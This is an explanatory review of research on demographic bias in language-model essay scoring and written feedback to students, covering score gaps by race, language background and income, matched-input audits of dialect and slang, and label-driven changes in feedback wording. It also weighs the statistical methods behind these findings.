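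The table gives some support to the second explanation. The languages fall in almost the same order when ranked by offset as when ranked by share of high essays (the rank correlation is about 0.96). Coarse bands would produce this pattern, because a stronger group probably has more essays near the top of every band. But a model that marked down features common among weaker groups would produce the same order, so the table does not rule out bias. The original human scores, or a second human rating of some of the essays, could settle the question.

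Gayed notes a similar result by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), whose tuned GPT-3.5 scored all four language groups they tested too high, German speakers most of all (SMD +0.29). The Hechinger Report cites a 2012 study in which e-rater, ETS's earlier scorer, instead tended to inflate the TOEFL scores of students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Some of them may have memorized well-built paragraphs that human graders recognized as off topic.

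Even precise human scores contain some random error, so students with the same score can differ in true quality. In PERSUADE, two graders' scores agreed with a QWK of about 0.75. Suppose that about 15% of the variance in the final scores, which combine the two, is noise, and that two groups' averages are half a standard deviation apart. Students from the two groups with the same final score would then differ in true quality by about 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.08 standard deviations on average, and a perfectly accurate model would show that gap between them.

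Kwako and Ormerod found gaps of about this size. Among students with the same human score, XLNet scored Black students 0.07 standard deviations below white students and girls 0.06 above boys. Both gaps were statistically significant. Because human graders' averages differed in the same directions, Kwako and Ormerod describe the model as magnifying human differences. But the human averages for Black and white students are about half a standard deviation apart, so random error in the human scores could account for the whole 0.07 gap.

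### Older software and younger pupils

*Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared three language models with PEG, a scoring program that dates from 1966 and now combines over 800 features of a text. Third and fourth graders in one US district wrote the 541 essays, and roughly 40% of these pupils were English language learners. Huang works for Measurement Incorporated, which owns PEG.

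All four scorers agreed less with human graders on essays by English language learners (ELLs) than on other pupils' essays. PEG's quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.80 for other pupils and 0.69 for ELLs. The figures were 0.74 and 0.67 for GPT-4o, 0.71 and 0.61 for Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.63 and 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. PEG had the widest gap, but it still agreed with human graders on ELLs' essays slightly more than any of the language models did.

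Other measures gave conflicting results. PEG's errors were on average 0.69 points larger for ELLs, on a scale from 6 to 30, while the language models' errors were not significantly larger. Among pupils with the same human score, ELL status had a significant effect on all three language models' total scores but not on PEG's. The effect was small, explaining 0.9% to 1.6% of the variance, and Huang and Wilson do not report whether it raised or lowered ELLs' scores.

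### Why the studies disagree

The table collects the main differences from human scores. Kwako and Ormerod's figures, in standard deviations, are for students with equal human scores.

| Group | Study and scorer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Asian American | The Hechinger Report, GPT-4o | 0.2 points lower, beyond the general deduction |
| | Kwako and Ormerod, XLNet | 0.07 above white students |
| Black | The Hechinger Report, GPT-4o | About the same deduction as white students |
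| | Kwako and Ormerod, XLNet | 0.07 below white students |
| Hispanic | The Hechinger Report, GPT-4o | About the same deduction as white students |
| | Kwako and Ormerod, XLNet | 0.06 below white students |
| Girls | Kwako and Ormerod, XLNet | 0.06 above boys |
| | Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Errors 0.06 points larger, direction unknown |
| ELLs or non-native speakers | Kwako and Ormerod, XLNet | 0.10 below other students, not significant |
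| | Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Errors 0.21 points larger if recognized, direction unknown |
| | Huang and Wilson, three language models | QWK lower by 0.07 to 0.10 |
| Low-income | Kwako and Ormerod, XLNet | 0.10 below other students, not significant |
| With a disability | Kwako and Ormerod, XLNet | 0.07 below other students |

Model grading appears biased against Asian American students in one study and in their favor in another. Much of this contradiction may come from how the studies compared scores. Johnson and Zhang compared group averages, which makes a model that compresses scores appear biased against strong groups. Kwako and Ormerod compared students with equal human scores. Because those scores contain errors, this method makes even an accurate model appear biased in favor of strong groups. Asian American students had the highest human average in PERSUADE, so the two methods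 shift their results in opposite directions. German speakers had the most essays in the high score band in the TOEFL data, and grading appeared to favor them when Gayed compared essays within bands.

The models also learned to grade in different ways. XLNet and Gemma were trained on human scores, so they could pick up the graders' habits. GPT-4o relied on its instructions, which included sample essays in some studies but not in Johnson and Zhang's.

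Group labels are also confusing. "Asian" refers to the strongest writers in a collection of American school essays, but in the TOEFL data it refers to Japanese and Korean speakers whose essays seldom reached the high band. A finding about one group is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### Adding generated essays to the training data

One proposed fix is to add essays from underrepresented groups to a scoring model's training data. Badola and colleagues tried this with DeBERTa, a small language model they trained on 10,875 PERSUADE essays. White students wrote 47% of these essays and Asian American students wrote 4%.

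To get more essays, the researchers gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o five essays at a time, all with the same score and all by students of one racial or ethnic group. The models had to infer the group and then write new essays in the same style that would earn the same score. They inferred the group poorly, with GPT-4 tending to guess "Asian" and GPT-4o "White", whatever the essays were like. So the researchers separated the new essays that followed a correct inference from those that followed a wrong one. They added each set to the training data in turn, between about 1,200 and 3,000 essays at a time, leaving out those based on white students' work. They then tested the scorer on 2,000 other student essays.

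| Training data | Asian American | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | QWK, all students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays only | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.826 |
| Plus GPT-4, correct group | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.826 |
| Plus GPT-4, wrong group | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.829 |
| Plus GPT-4o, correct group | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.825 |
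| Plus GPT-4o, wrong group | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.833 |

Every set of generated essays brought each group's SMD closer to zero, which Badola and colleagues describe as reducing bias. But the original scorer had been too generous to all groups, including white students, by nearly the same amount. The highest and lowest SMDs were 0.03 apart before the generated essays were used and 0.03 to 0.07 apart afterward. The generated essays corrected the scorer's general leniency but did not measurably narrow the gaps between groups.

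Even the improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same 2,000 essays to choose the best version of each scorer and to test it. Only 98 of those essays were by Asian American students, so differences of a few hundredths in that column could be due to chance.

The generated essays helped even when they did not resemble a group's writing. Those based on a wrong inference worked about as well as the others, and one such set produced the highest QWK. Badola and colleagues do not know which property of the generated text caused the improvement. Adding the same number of generated essays without regard to group would show whether targeting a group helps.

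## Grading the same answer with changed wording or a changed student

Researchers use matched-input audits to look for the causes of gaps between groups. They may change an answer's wording, such as by rewriting it in slang, or its supposed author, such as by naming a different school in a note above the essay.

Changing a note about the student leaves the answer itself unchanged. Rewording the answer is riskier because the rewrite may drop a step or blur a claim, which would justify a lower score. Some researchers instead change a detail in the answer, such as the shop where the student's mother buys food, to hint at the student's background, but this also slightly changes what the answer is about.

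In the test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o could sometimes infer a writer's first language from the wording. A lower score for non-native phrasing may therefore result from the errors or from the model's inference about the writer.

### When style should count

Taking points off for nonstandard grammar is legitimate only if the rubric gives credit for standard grammar. Many essay rubrics do, and a model that follows one will lower the scores of students who write in a dialect. A school that thinks this is unfair should change the rubric. Even under such a rubric, the points should come off only the grammar score. If the errors also lower the score for evidence or reasoning, the student is penalized twice for them.

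A mathematics rubric usually gives no reason to lower a score for nonstandard English. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues use a rubric adapted from Illustrative Mathematics, an American curriculum. The rubric gives 4 points for complete and correct work with a full explanation and 0 for no attempt, and it has no criterion for language. "They is not the same" explains as much as "they are not the same". A student can still lose points for an explanation that nobody can follow, because the rubric requires an explanation.

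### Slang costs an essay up to two points

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers, producing 180 altered answers. Two publicly downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, graded the originals and the rewrites from 1 to 10. Both models had instructions not to penalize grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, informal language or nonstandard English.

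| Average points lost | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Essays, non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Essays, grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mathematics, all three changes | 0.12–0.13 | 0.13–0.20 |
| Programming, all three changes | 0.00–0.02 | 0.05–0.12 |

The last two rows are ranges because the study's results table lists only ten of the 18 combinations of model, subject and change. The ranges follow from those ten results and each model's overall average, which counts gains and losses alike.

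Llama's penalty for informal essays varied little. Its scores were whole numbers, and the reported statistics imply that at least 16 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points. With 18 tests, a cautious threshold for significance is a p-value below about 0.003. Five of the six essay results meet it, and the exception is Qwen's penalty for grammar errors (p = 0.010). Qwen's penalty for non-native phrasing in mathematics (p = 0.017) also misses the threshold.

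Every prompt included an instruction to ignore style, yet the essay penalty remained. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that such an instruction fails to prevent bias. It may still have reduced the penalty a good deal, but nobody knows how large the penalty would have been without it.

The small losses in mathematics are only limited evidence that the models grade slang fairly. Both models gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks, and their scores had no correlation with the researchers' own. A model that gives almost everyone a 10 has little chance to penalize slang. The result therefore provides little information about how the models would treat slang in half-right answers, where the grader has to decide how much the student understood.

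The mathematics rewrites seem to have kept their content. An informal solution that ends "just divide by 2 and boom x = 4" has the same steps as the formal one. Essays are harder to rewrite faithfully because slang can make a careful argument vaguer. Jadhav and colleagues scored each question once rather than each version, and they describe no outside reader who compared the versions. Occasional rewriting errors would not lower nearly every essay's score by two points, but a general loss of precision might explain part of the penalty.

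Human scores for each version would also show whether people can ignore style when told to. They may not be much better at this than language models. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of language models as reviewers of scientific papers, cites preliminary evidence that people rate the same research lower when the English seems non-native.

### Dialect in real mathematics answers

Siedahmed and colleagues took 394 real student answers from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform for American schools. Each answer had one of four grammatical features of African American English. One feature is "be" for something habitual or general, as in "they be similar". A researcher copied each answer and replaced that feature with standard English, leaving everything else unchanged, including typos.

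GPT-4o gave the originals an average of 1.36 out of 4 and the standardized copies 1.39. The difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.13 to +0.09 points). These scores are far from the maximum, so GPT-4o could easily have taken points off for dialect. This makes the result better evidence than the mathematics results from Llama and Qwen.

The evidence is still limited. The interval includes gaps larger than a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual threshold for flagging a group. It is also almost as wide as it would be for two unrelated sets of answers, so pairing the answers added little precision. Many copies also kept other features of the dialect, so the test compared answers with more dialect to answers with slightly less.

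At least one "standard" copy changed the meaning of the original answer. A student wrote "no one can't pay no more than 12$ dollars", which in the dialect means nobody can pay more than $12. The copy reads "any one can pay more", which is the opposite claim. A few such mistakes could hide a small penalty for dialect or create a false one.

Siedahmed and colleagues also tried a second set of instructions, which named the four features and told GPT-4o not to grade on them. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the originals and 0.26 for the standardized copies. The large rise in both suggests that the new instructions made GPT-4o more lenient in general, perhaps because they no longer required a complete explanation for a 4. Siedahmed and colleagues cite better evidence that instructions help, from earlier experiments in which GPT-4 graded essays. In those experiments, describing the dialect to the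 model reduced the penalty but did not eliminate it.

### Signs of family wealth

*Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a study for the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, tested whether hints of family income affect mathematics grades. Eight models graded two worksheets 30 times each. In one, the student's mother buys organic quinoa at Whole Foods, and other problems mention a Tesla and violin recitals. In the other, she buys rice at Dollar General, and the problems mention a pickup truck and quinceañeras. Each worksheet had four correct answers out of six, so the correct grade for both was 67%.

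| Model | Score for the poorer student minus score for the wealthier one |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −10.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −2.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.00 (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.00 |

The five zeros came from models that gave both worksheets 100 every time, although a third of the answers were wrong. These zeros are not evidence of fairness, because a grader that misses every error cannot penalize one student's errors more than another's.

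*GenAI and Equity*, Warr's slides on the same test, gives average scores across all models of 97.23 for the wealthier student and 95.82 for the poorer one. Five models always gave 100, so the other three must have averaged about 93 and 89, still far above 67. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score for the poorer student was therefore the more accurate of its two. Its 10-point gap came from extra leniency toward the wealthier student, which is still unfair because that student gets credit for wrong answers.

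All eight models are now old, and some models of that period marked even simple sums poorly. Warr also had three models grade five sums, two of which were right. Gemini 2.0 Flash always gave 20, and Claude Sonnet 4 100.

The arithmetic on the two worksheets was meant to be identical. The study's abstract gives one answer as $23.03 for the wealthier student and $23.0 for the poorer one, but this is probably a typing error, since Warr's slides have $23.03 in both. The stories differ in more than wealth, so the gap can't be attributed to wealth alone. Packages of rice at $8.99 each are an odd purchase at a discount store, and a quinceañera suggests a Latino family as well as a modest income. The 30 repetitions make the result precise for this pair of worksheets, but another pair might give a different result.

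### Race stated and race implied

Much of the early concern about these cues comes from tests of ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. In *Implicit bias in large language models*, Warr, Oster and Isaac (2024) gave it identical passages of student writing with different descriptions of the student. Mentioning race raised scores compared with giving no description, but scores did not differ significantly between students described as "Black" and "White". They did differ significantly when the description only implied race. Mishra (2023) reports in *BAIS*, a summary of the study, that students described as coming from low-income families or public schools scored substantially lower than those described as affluent students at elite private schools.

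In *Racist or just biased?*, Warr, Mishra and Oster (2024) found that mentioning that a student was "Black" raised the score, while mentioning an "inner-city school" lowered it. They suspect that OpenAI had trained the model not to react badly to an explicit mention of race, though they can't prove it. The passages were identical, but "inner-city school" suggests poverty as well as race, so it is less certain what that cue meant.

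Warr, Oster and Isaac also found that bias was more likely when the descriptions changed within a single chat. A teacher who pastes a whole class's essays into one conversation creates a similar situation.

Later models also gave higher scores when given personal details about the student. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, a 2026 conference study, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 score writing by 652 adolescents with and without demographic information. Including it raised scores by about 2 points out of 100. White students gained 1.73 points and Hispanic students 1.75, while Black students' scores did not change significantly. The study interprets the increase as possible overcorrection in favor of marginalized students, but this pattern suggests the models may simply score more generously when given information about the writer. When the prompt also included a rubric, scores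 did not differ significantly from those for the writing alone.

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, asked ChatGPT to grade a third grader's story twice, changing only "White" to "Black". The score fell from 1 to 0 out of 2, and the comments mentioned "numerous" spelling and grammar errors instead of "several". This evidence is weaker because each version got only one reply, so chance could explain the difference.

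To make the cue less obvious, Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024), in *GenAI is Racist. Period*, changed one word in a short essay on "How I prepare to learn" so that the student listened to either classical music or rap. Five models graded each version 50 times. The classical version scored higher on average with every model, but only GPT-4 Turbo's gap, 1.7 points out of 100, was significant. Claude 3 Opus also wrote its comments at a ninth-grade reading level for the classical fan and an eighth-grade level for the rap fan.

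Readers objected that many websites credit classical music with helping concentration, so changing the word may have changed the content of an essay about preparing to learn. Warr, Mishra and Oster then replaced classical music with country, which listeners also associate with white Americans. The scoring gap disappeared, and three of the five models scored the rap version slightly higher. This suggests that the models were responding to something about classical music, such as its link with studying or social class, more than to the race of rap fans.

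The repeat also shows how much scores vary by themselves. GPT-4o gave the rap essay an average of 83.5 in the first experiment and 85.1 in the second, a difference about as large as GPT-4 Turbo's significant gap.

Results outside education also depend on which cue signals a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a test with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects. It also describes a study of hiring, lending and medical decisions that changed only people's names, in which none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. An audit that finds no effect of the word "Black" or of a name therefore can't rule out an effect of dialect or of a school.

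### A tutoring charity finds no blatant racism

UPchieve, a nonprofit that offers free volunteer tutoring, wanted to use language models to estimate students' math skills from tutoring chats. UPchieve's head of product, Chris Shaw, said in Digital Promise's *How Three Organizations Are Using GenAI to Advance Equity* that the team "couldn't find any blatant racism" in the models.

UPchieve's *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments* tested GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. When the models completed sentences about European Americans and African Americans, they were slightly more positive about African Americans. In the main test, the models read transcripts of 66 real sessions and estimated each student's score on a standardized test taken within a week of the session. The errors in these estimates did not differ significantly between racial groups.

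This was a group comparison, though UPchieve had planned a matched-input audit. The team tried to have models rewrite the transcripts in African American English and in a mix of Spanish and English, but dropped the plan because the models produced ordinary Spanish or an outdated, stereotyped dialect. Any audit that relies on a model to write the dialect version risks testing a stereotype instead of the dialect people use.

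The main test could reliably have detected only a very large bias. Its published statistics imply that the analysis included about 46 sessions in five groups, or roughly nine per group. With groups this small, a comparison of two groups has 80% power only for differences of at least about 1.3 standard deviations. UPchieve calls the results indicative rather than definitive.

The team learned more from the models' explanations, which showed that the models often assessed "professionalism" and "engagement" although the instructions told them to judge only mathematics. The models also tended to accept students' statements that they were bad at math, whether or not the statements were true. UPchieve suggests that this could hurt students from cultures that value modesty. Asian students did have the largest gap between real and estimated scores, but the gap was not significant. A matched-input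 audit could test the idea directly by adding "I'm bad at math" to half the copies of a transcript and leaving the student's work unchanged.

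## Written feedback on student work

Matched-input audits can test comments as well as scores, but two sets of comments are harder to compare than two numbers. Comments can differ in what they cover, how they judge the work and how they address the student. One research team compared comments by counting words, and another by measuring how much they differ in meaning.

### One added sentence

In *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), a Stanford University study, four models commented on 600 eighth-grade essays from PERSUADE. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

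Each model received a neutral prompt to act as a middle school English teacher and write comments that would "best address the student's needs". Twelve variants each added one sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class." Each model commented on each essay 13 times, which produced 31,200 sets of comments.

The neutral prompt is a request for feedback that suits the student's needs, and the added sentence is the only information about the student apart from the essay. The audit therefore shows how models adapt their feedback when a product prompts them to. The changes might be smaller if the model were told to judge only the writing.

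Tan and colleagues compared comments for students labeled Black, Hispanic or Asian with comments for students labeled White. They also compared comments for female and male students, low-achieving and high-achieving students, and unmotivated and motivated students. For English language learners and students with a learning disability, they used comments from the neutral prompt as the comparison.

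### Finding the words that mark a label

Linguists call a group *marked* when people treat it as a departure from an unstated norm. In *Marked Personas* (2023), Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky used this idea to find the words that distinguish models' descriptions of one group from their descriptions of the default group. Tan and colleagues later applied the idea to feedback.

The obvious ways of finding the words that distinguish one group's texts from another's work badly. Subtracting one group's word frequencies from the other's mostly picks out common words like "the" and "to", and dividing them mostly picks out rare ones. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) demonstrated this with US Senate speeches on abortion. The odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times higher for Republicans than for Democrats, but the odds of using "April" were 7.4 times higher.

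Their solution, which Tan and colleagues adopted, is to add some imaginary text to both sides and then to ask how certain each difference is. The imaginary text, called a *prior*, contains every word at its usual rate, so it pulls both sides toward "no difference" and has the most effect on rare words. Suppose a word occurs a times among the A words of feedback with a label and b times among the B words without it. The prior has P words, and p of them are this word. The difference in log-odds is

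D = ln[(a + p) ÷ (A + P − a − p)] − ln[(b + p) ÷ (B + P − b − p)],

and dividing it by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

z = D ÷ √[1/(a + p) + 1/(b + p)].

In a hypothetical example with 100,000 words of feedback on each side and a prior of 10,000 words, "spelling" occurs 300 times with the label and 200 times without it, so p is 25, D is 0.37 and z is about 4.3. If "semicolon" occurs six times with the label and twice without it, D is much larger, at 0.98, but z is only 1.3. The threshold for significance is 1.96, so "spelling" counts as a marked word and "semicolon" does not.

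Tan and colleagues removed function words, words about the essay topics, and words that occurred fewer than 30 times. They kept words that were significant for more than one model, merged near-synonyms, and took the 20 with the highest z-scores for each label. For ELLs, the list includes "spelling", "vocabulary", "verb", "apostrophe", "correct" and "mistake".

The last step was to measure how much of the feedback consists of these words:

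concentration = 100 × (marked words in the feedback) ÷ (all words in the feedback),

again leaving out function words and topic words. With the neutral prompt, words from the ELL list made up 4.9% of the feedback. Adding the sentence about the ELL designation raised this by 3.8 percentage points, to 8.7%, an increase of 78%. In comments with 200 countable words, the number of marked words would go from about 10 to about 17. The estimate comes from a regression that also accounts for the essay's score, the real student's background, the topic and the model.

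### What changed with each label

| Label | Neutral prompt | With the label | With the contrasting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-achieving | 10.6% | 13.0% | 6.4% (high-achieving) |
| ELL | 4.9% | 8.7% | – |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% | – |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% | 6.8% (motivated) |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% (White) |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% (White) |
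| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% | 5.7% (male) |

Each row has its own word list, so the percentages are comparable across a row but not down a column.

Comments for English language learners focused on grammar and spelling, and used words such as "evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument" less often. Students with a learning disability were advised to write shorter, simpler sentences, often in comments that began with "let's". Low achievers got brief corrections, while high achievers were told that their arguments were "compelling" and that they might "consider" expanding them. Unmotivated students got cheerful encouragement ("Interesting start!"), and motivated students got more direct criticism.

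Adding racial labels introduced cultural themes into GPT-4o's feedback. One comment to a student labeled Black was "Your personal story is powerful!", and other comments to this group mentioned leadership and history. Students labeled Hispanic got reminders about standard English and suggestions to write about family. A student labeled Asian got advice to capitalize "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail". Students labeled White more often got advice to avoid the first person and add evidence from the article.

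Girls got warmer comments, such as "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", and GPT-3.5 Turbo used the phrase "girls like us". Comments to boys focused more on evidence and reasoning. But the gender label changed the concentration by 0.6 points, less than any other label did.

The neutral feedback's share of "low-achieving" words, 10.6%, was closer to the share for low achievers than to that for high achievers. Tan told The Hechinger Report that this default feedback was rather discouraging and focused on corrections. A school that removes every label would therefore still be choosing a style of teaching, which may not be a good one.

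Names had a much weaker and less consistent effect than labels, and their effects were often noisy. When the prompt contained only a name, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily, names associated with Black Americans raised the share of words from the "Black" list. Names that were not white or not male also slightly raised the share of words from the "learning disability" and "unmotivated" lists. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), which had models describe themselves as members of various groups, also found fewer stereotyped descriptions when the prompt used names instead of explicit labels. A teacher who leaves a first name on an essay is probably taking a smaller risk than one who adds a note about the student's race.

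### The same habits in human teachers

Psychologists have documented a similar habit in people, called *positive feedback bias*, of giving minority students more favorable comments than white students for work of equal quality. Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?* describes a 2012 study by Kent Harber and colleagues that found this bias among 113 white middle and high school teachers.

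*Feedback withholding bias* is the tendency to leave out criticism. *The feedback withholding bias* (Croft, 2011) reports two experiments in which people highlighted good and bad writing in essays attributed to a white or a minority author. They highlighted as much good writing for both. In the second experiment, they highlighted less bad writing when the essay was attributed to a Black author. The bias was strongest among people who wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced but had little personal motivation to avoid prejudice.

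Tan and colleagues see both habits in the models' comments to students labeled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled. Their word lists support this better for some labels than for others. In comments to students labeled Black, "great" and "excellent" became more common, while "unclear" and "avoid" became rarer. The list for the Hispanic label contains no such plain praise.

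According to the study's discussion, feedback to Black students, like feedback to ELLs, was also written as if their English were limited. Yet "spelling", "grammar" and "correct" were all rarer in comments to Black students than to white students. "Polished" was more common, but that is weak evidence that the feedback assumed limited English.

The patterns for ELLs and Hispanic students look less like withholding criticism. These students got more correction of their language and less discussion of their ideas, whereas Croft's participants criticized less. A teacher worried about seeming prejudiced would be unlikely to add grammar corrections.

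Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models are "picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". This is plausible, since models learn from human text, but the study did not test where the patterns come from. Developers also train models to be polite and encouraging, and much published advice for teachers recommends connecting lessons to students' cultures. Either could produce praise and cultural references even if the training data contained no biased feedback from teachers.

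Similarity to human feedback would be a weak defense of language models' feedback. *From Sentence-Corrections to Deeper Dialogue* (Mah, Tan and colleagues) identified feedback practices of highly skilled teachers that language models did not show at all.

### How far to trust the word counts

The main statistical weakness is that Tan and colleagues chose the marked words from the same feedback in which they then counted them, which exaggerates the effect. Suppose someone tosses 1,000 fair coins 100 times each and picks the 20 coins with the most heads. Those coins will average about 62 heads, but they will average about 50 if tossed another 100 times each. Similarly, some words reach a top-20 list partly by luck, and counting them in the same text includes that luck in the measured effect.

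Chance can't explain the whole result. A word had to be significant for more than one model, and under a 5% threshold a word with no real link to the label would pass in the same direction for at least two of four models only about 0.4% of the time, or about four words in a vocabulary of 1,000. The z-scores are probably somewhat too high, because the formula treats every word as independent, while a comment that mentions spelling once often mentions it again. The ELL increase of 3.8 points (standard error 0.14) is far too large to result from selection. The gender increase of 0.6 points is much less certain.

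The usual remedy is to choose the words using one half of the essays and count them in the other half. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) recommends such a split whenever researchers discover what to measure by reading the data. Tan and colleagues did build separate word lists for the two essay topics. The lists shared 63% to 72% of their top words for achievement, ELL status, disability and motivation, but only 24% to 38% for race and gender. They note that many of the other words were near-synonyms, but the low overlap suggests that comments about race and gender depend a good deal on the assignment. For example, a model has more opportunity to mention leadership in feedback on a letter about community service than on an essay about Mars.

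Another problem is that concentration measures a word's share of the comments, not how many times it appears. Suppose a set of comments has 100 countable words, and 10 of them are about evidence. If the model adds 25 words about the student's culture and removes nothing, the share of words about evidence drops from 10% to 8%. "Evidence" would then be listed among the words that the student sees less, although the student received the same criticism. Counting the critical comments on each essay would show whether models withheld any.

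That requires people to read the comments. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) argues that claims about how two sets of texts differ in substance need human labeling as well as a split sample. Tan and colleagues read comments containing the top words and agreed on what each word meant there, but they did this to interpret the lists and did not make an independent count.

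The study gives good evidence that labels change what models write, and for some labels the change is large. But no student read the feedback, so the study did not measure learning or show whether these changes make students write worse. Students might ignore the feedback, or they might learn more from eight words on a missing counterargument than from 80 on apostrophes.

### Gendered words in the essay and a stated gender

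Du and colleagues measured differences in meaning instead of counting words. They used *sentence embeddings*, in which a separate model converts each text into a long list of numbers (3,072 in this study) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If θ is the angle between two lists when they are treated as directions in space, then

cosine distance = 1 − cos θ.

Texts that point in the same direction have a distance of zero.

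In one experiment, the researchers swapped the gendered words in 300 essays with male words and 300 with female words, using a list of 192 pairs such as "he" and "she". In another, they left the essays unchanged and described the author in the prompt as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. Six models commented on every version. The table shows effect sizes, for which 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

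| Model | Male words made female | Female words made male | John or Emily in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 0.02 | 1.19 |

Changing male words in an essay to female ones shifted all six models' feedback, but the reverse change shifted none. Three of the models also responded to the description of the author. Du and colleagues suggest that the other three may have safeguards against explicit mentions of gender that do not cover gendered words in an essay.

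Part of the first result has a simpler explanation. Feedback often repeats an essay's words, so comments on an essay that uses "she" will contain "she", and the embedding will change even if the advice is identical. This alone would cause a shift in both directions, but the essays differed between the two directions. Some of the male ones were about the Seagoing Cowboys, the subject of a reading passage, and the swap turned these into "Seagoing Cowgirls", which changes the topic as well as the gender. Replacing gendered words in the comments with neutral ones before calculating the distances would show how much of the shift remains.

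The test of statistical significance also seems not to have kept each essay's comments together. To estimate the distance expected by chance, the researchers shuffled the comments 5,000 times and measured the distances again. In their repeat test on unchanged essays, GPT-5 mini's two sets of comments were 0.1610 apart on average, and shuffled comments were 0.1612 apart. The first figure should have been much smaller, because two comments on one essay should be much more alike than comments on two different essays. If so, the test compared the two sets as wholes, which can still reveal a difference but is less precise than a matched-input audit.

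Distance measures only how much feedback differs, so it can't show whether girls got worse feedback. To check this, Du and colleagues read samples from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. They report that comments to John left him more choice ("You could have...") and comments to Emily used more commands ("Avoid overly complex sentences"). The underlying counts are close. GPT-4o mini's score for language that supports a student's independence was 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, so Emily's score was closer to John's than to Alex's. The samples also came from the parts of the data where the groups differed most, so the contrast looks stronger than it is in typical comments.

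In the Stanford word lists, however, "consider" and "may", which leave the student a choice, were more common in comments to girls, and "try" was more common in comments to boys. The two studies agree that feedback to girls is more personal and emotional, but their evidence conflicts on whether it is also more controlling.

### When adapting to a label is justified

Few educators want feedback that ignores who the student is. According to The Hechinger Report, many argue that acknowledging students' identities makes them more engaged. Tan and colleagues write that adapting to a student may be better than "blindness" if the vendor is open about how the product adapts and accountable for it.

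Experimental evidence supports adapting feedback, because identical comments can affect students differently. Cohen, Steele and Ross gave Black and white students critical feedback. When students received only criticism, Black students were less motivated than white students and thought the evaluator was more biased. When the evaluator also invoked high standards and expressed confidence that the student could reach them, Black students responded as positively as white students.

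This doesn't justify what the models did, though. Softening the criticism with praise worked less well than the successful approach, which kept the criticism and explained it. That approach also doesn't require a label, because a teacher can give every student high standards and reassurance.

The opposing argument is that the essays in the audits were identical except for their labels, so nothing in the writing gave a reason to discuss grammar with one student and evidence with another. Tanya Baker, who directs the National Writing Project, told The Hechinger Report that she worried Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better.

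Whether a student's label should change the feedback depends largely on whether it adds relevant information that the essay lacks. An ELL designation sometimes does. A native speaker who omits an article may have made a slip, while a student whose first language has no articles may not know the rule, and only the second student needs it explained. But the designation does not justify giving less feedback on the argument. "Learning disability" is a vaguer label because it covers students with very different difficulties, and race and gender provide no information about what a particular paragraph needs.

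Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, adds that a teacher who decides to start with encouragement, or to focus on grammar, does so for one student she knows. A model applies the same pattern to every student with the label. In the Stanford data, a label often affected the marked words about ten times as much as the characteristics of the real student or the essay did. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers chose words that responded to labels, but it suggests that the models gave a great deal of weight to a one-sentence description.

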